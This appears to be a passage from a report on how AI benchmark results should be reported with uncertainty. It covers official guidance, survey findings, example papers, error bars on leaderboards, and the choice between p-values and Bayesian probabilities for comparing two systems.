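An abstract is too short for all this, but it can include the most important part: "A succeeded on 60 of 100 queries and B on 50, a lead of 10 points (95% interval 0 to 20)."

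### Guidance from official bodies, laboratories and conferences

In several 2026 documents on AI evaluation, official bodies agree that a score should be reported with its uncertainty. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST asks in the draft for confidence intervals or standard errors and for claims that stay within the benchmark's scope.

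The NIST draft, as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), names both run noise and item noise as sources of variation, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results beside the totals. The Princeton researchers want NIST to ask for each task's variation between runs as well. Two agents with the same average can be very different to work with if one always fails on the same tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, and the other fails on different tasks each time. Item-level results show this variation if they list every run separately.

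NIST's other document, AI 800-3, asks evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. NIST notes that the ordinary interval, based on the spread of results across questions, is valid for performance on similar new questions but wider than necessary for performance on the benchmark's own questions. A regression model that estimates each question's difficulty can give narrower intervals for new questions, but it requires more assumptions. Even when the 95% level is right, a report therefore needs to state which of these two kinds of performance the interval describes and which model produced it.

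The most detailed list is in *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It says evaluators should report standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian credible intervals. They should also name the method that combines several attempts, such as pass@k or a majority vote, and record which settings they tried and discarded. This covers much of the list above. The main gap is the paired comparison, because interpreting results is outside the document's scope.

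One of its rules of thumb works poorly for small sets. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 100 items, that leaves 20 to 30 for the final score, so its interval has a half-width of 17 to 20 points at a success rate of 50%. The document says that the percentages are only a starting point and that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. When there are few items in total, the number kept for the final score matters at least as much.

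The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%, and another answers 87. The paper suggests that because the intervals overlap, there may be no reason to think either model is better. That conclusion is right in this case, since even a 4 to 0 split on the questions that only one model got right gives an exact p-value of 0.125. But overlapping intervals don't always justify it. A model that answers 90 has an interval from 83% to 94%, which also overlaps with the first model's, yet if it got the same 83 questions right and seven more, the exact p-value would be 0.016.

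Conferences mainly ask researchers to disclose how they measured uncertainty. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asks in its paper checklist (which appears in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, 2026) whether the main results have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. It also asks which sources of variation the error bars capture, how the researchers calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. A paper can meet these requests with error bars that cover only variation between runs, as long as it states this.

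Some researchers' recommendations go beyond the conference checklist in some respects. Miller, writing at Anthropic, recommends analyzing paired differences, which the checklist does not mention. Ortin proposes a minimum standard for software engineering that requires an interval for every main result, the number of runs, and the stopping rule. The standard also distinguishes stability, which is how much a system varies between runs, from the precision of its average. More runs make the average more precise without making the system more stable.

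### What researchers publish

Most benchmark papers report much less than this guidance recommends. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks, published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of them, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that summarizes the review, rightly adds that a difference reported without these is not necessarily noise. A 30-point gap on 500 items, for example, is real whether or not the paper prints an interval.

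The review also found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking the items that were easiest to get. An interval for such a set describes other items found in the same way, which may be unlike the tasks users care about, so the report should include the source of the items.

Some retrieval papers from 2026 do much better. *MemX* (Sun, 2026) tests a memory system for AI assistants that looks up facts from earlier conversations. The paper defines Hit@k, gives the number of queries behind each score, and reports Wilson intervals with their formula. In the first of two small tests, the right memory ranked first for 21 of 23 queries, or 91.3%, with an interval from 73% to 98%. The rate of correctly returning nothing when no answer exists is based on only two queries. The paper reports it as 50%, with an interval from 9% to 91%, so readers can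 see that it is too imprecise to be useful.

The abstract omits the confidence intervals. It reports the 91.3% and the second test's score of 100% beside a total of 43 queries, but those scores come from 23 and 14 queries respectively. The other six queries have no right answer. The paper also treats the 14 successes out of 14 as confirmation that the system "reliably" finds the main topic, although the lower bound of that score's confidence interval is 78%. The paper discloses that the threshold for rejecting weak results was chosen by trying several values on the same 43 queries.

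*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) reports the paired difference in its abstract. The researchers tested a language model on the same 199 questions with and without tools for searching and reading a research group's own papers. Accuracy (Success@1) was 38.7% without the tools and 87.4% with them, a gain of 48.7 points (95% interval 40.7 to 56.8). The abstract omits the discordant counts, but they can be estimated from the gain and its interval. If it is an ordinary normal interval, about 114 questions were discordant, of which the model got about 105 right only with the tools and about nine only without them. The researchers also released the results for each question, so readers can check these estimates.

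The abstract also claims, on weaker evidence, that even without internet access, two versions of the system scored higher than the 66.0% accuracy published for PaperQA2, an earlier system. Removing internet access lowered scores by 17 to 21 points, which would bring a score of 87.4% down to between 66% and 70%. A lead of four points or less over another team's published score needs its own interval. The published margin of 1.2 points for PaperQA2 is little help, because a standard error that small would require about 1,560 questions if it included item noise.

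*MuninAI* counts unanswered questions as failures when computing accuracy but excludes them from the denominator when computing precision. By the same definitions, PaperQA2 has an accuracy of 66.0% and a precision of 85.2%, so a report that called either figure "the success rate" would mislead.

### Error bars on leaderboards

A leaderboard with one error bar per system is easy to read, and each bar correctly shows the uncertainty in that system's own score. However, the bars are not a reliable way to compare two systems. The uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on how many items the systems disagree on, which the bars do not show, so no choice of bar length can be right for every pair.

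Readers also misjudge error bars. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Sarah Belia and colleagues, who asked published researchers to move two averages with error bars until the difference was just significant. The 473 responses showed that many confused standard errors with confidence intervals and overlooked whether the two averages came from the same subjects (a paired comparison) or different ones (an unpaired comparison).

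A table of all pairs avoids the problem, but it requires 45 comparisons for ten systems and 190 for twenty, and it needs a correction for the number of comparisons. Kotawala points out that public leaderboards keep changing, so readers can check them at any time and pick out a gap that happens to be large. A test that allows for this roughly doubled the threshold and left one more pair of neighboring systems on MMLU-Pro unresolved.

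One compromise is for a site to compare every system with a single reference, which takes only 19 comparisons for twenty systems. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a paper on the environmental cost of AI research, compared other models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on yes-or-no questions about 200 papers. It used Dunnett's test, which corrects for several comparisons with the same reference, and found no significant difference for four of the models. The method cannot rank those four against one another or show that they are as good as Gemini, which would take an equivalence test.

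A site can also compare only neighbors in the ranking. Kotawala suggests printing the benchmark's size divided by the number of items needed to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. For A and B, that is 100/196, or 0.51. For a single pair, this ratio contains the same information as a p-value but is easier to interpret, since 0.51 means the benchmark has about half the items needed.

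Shorter bars are a rougher solution. If Wang's rule of thumb holds and the difference has about the same standard error as one score, bars of one standard error each way stop overlapping at about the point where the difference becomes significant. A's bar would run from 55.1% to 64.9% and B's from 45.0% to 55.0%, so they would almost touch, which fits a p-value near 0.05. But the rule does not hold for every pair, and many readers would mistake these bars for 95% intervals.

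The best arrangement is probably an ordinary 95% error bar for each system and a page where readers can choose any two systems and see the paired result. This needs little data. Twenty systems and 100 items produce 2,000 ones and zeros, from which anyone can calculate all 190 comparisons. The Canadian institute advises keeping some test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but a site can publish the results by item number without revealing the questions.

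### p-values or posterior probabilities

The p-value of 0.052 for A and B is the chance, if the systems were equally good, of a split more uneven than 18 to 8 in either direction, plus half the chance of one exactly that uneven. It is easy to misread as a 5.2% chance that the systems are equally good. A team choosing between A and B would rather know how likely A is to be better, which a Bayesian analysis can estimate. With a uniform prior for A's share of the discordant queries, the probability that A is better is 97.4%. A normal approximation with a flat prior gives an 84% probability that A's lead is at least five points, which may matter more if switching systems is expensive.

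Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, among others, for small evaluation sets. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* also uses Bayesian multilevel models, along with the bootstrap, to estimate the uncertainty of a score that combines several tasks.

The answer depends on the prior. The uniform prior gives no weight to A and B being equally good, and a reader who gives that a 50% chance beforehand ends up only about 60% sure that A is better. Suppose instead that past changes to the system typically moved its score by about three points in either direction. A normal prior with that standard deviation gives an 85% probability that A is better, an expected lead of 2.6 points and an 18% chance that the lead is five points or more.

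This dependence on the prior is partly an advantage. The third prior is based on knowledge about how large improvements tend to be, and it corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate leads, which a p-value cannot do. But a team could also choose a prior after seeing which one gives the most impressive result.

With a uniform prior, the Bayesian probability that A is better is exactly one minus half the two-sided mid-p value (1 − 0.052/2 = 0.974). Reporting "97% likely to be better" therefore adds no information to "p = 0.052," although it sounds more convincing. A team that announces a winner whenever this probability is above 97.5% makes as many false claims as one that uses the mid-p test at the 5% level, and it makes more if it checks after every 20 queries or picks the best of five versions.

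A report can therefore give either number. If it gives a probability, it also needs to state the prior and show the result under a more skeptical prior. Reporting the discordant counts, 18 and 8, matters more because readers can calculate both numbers from them.
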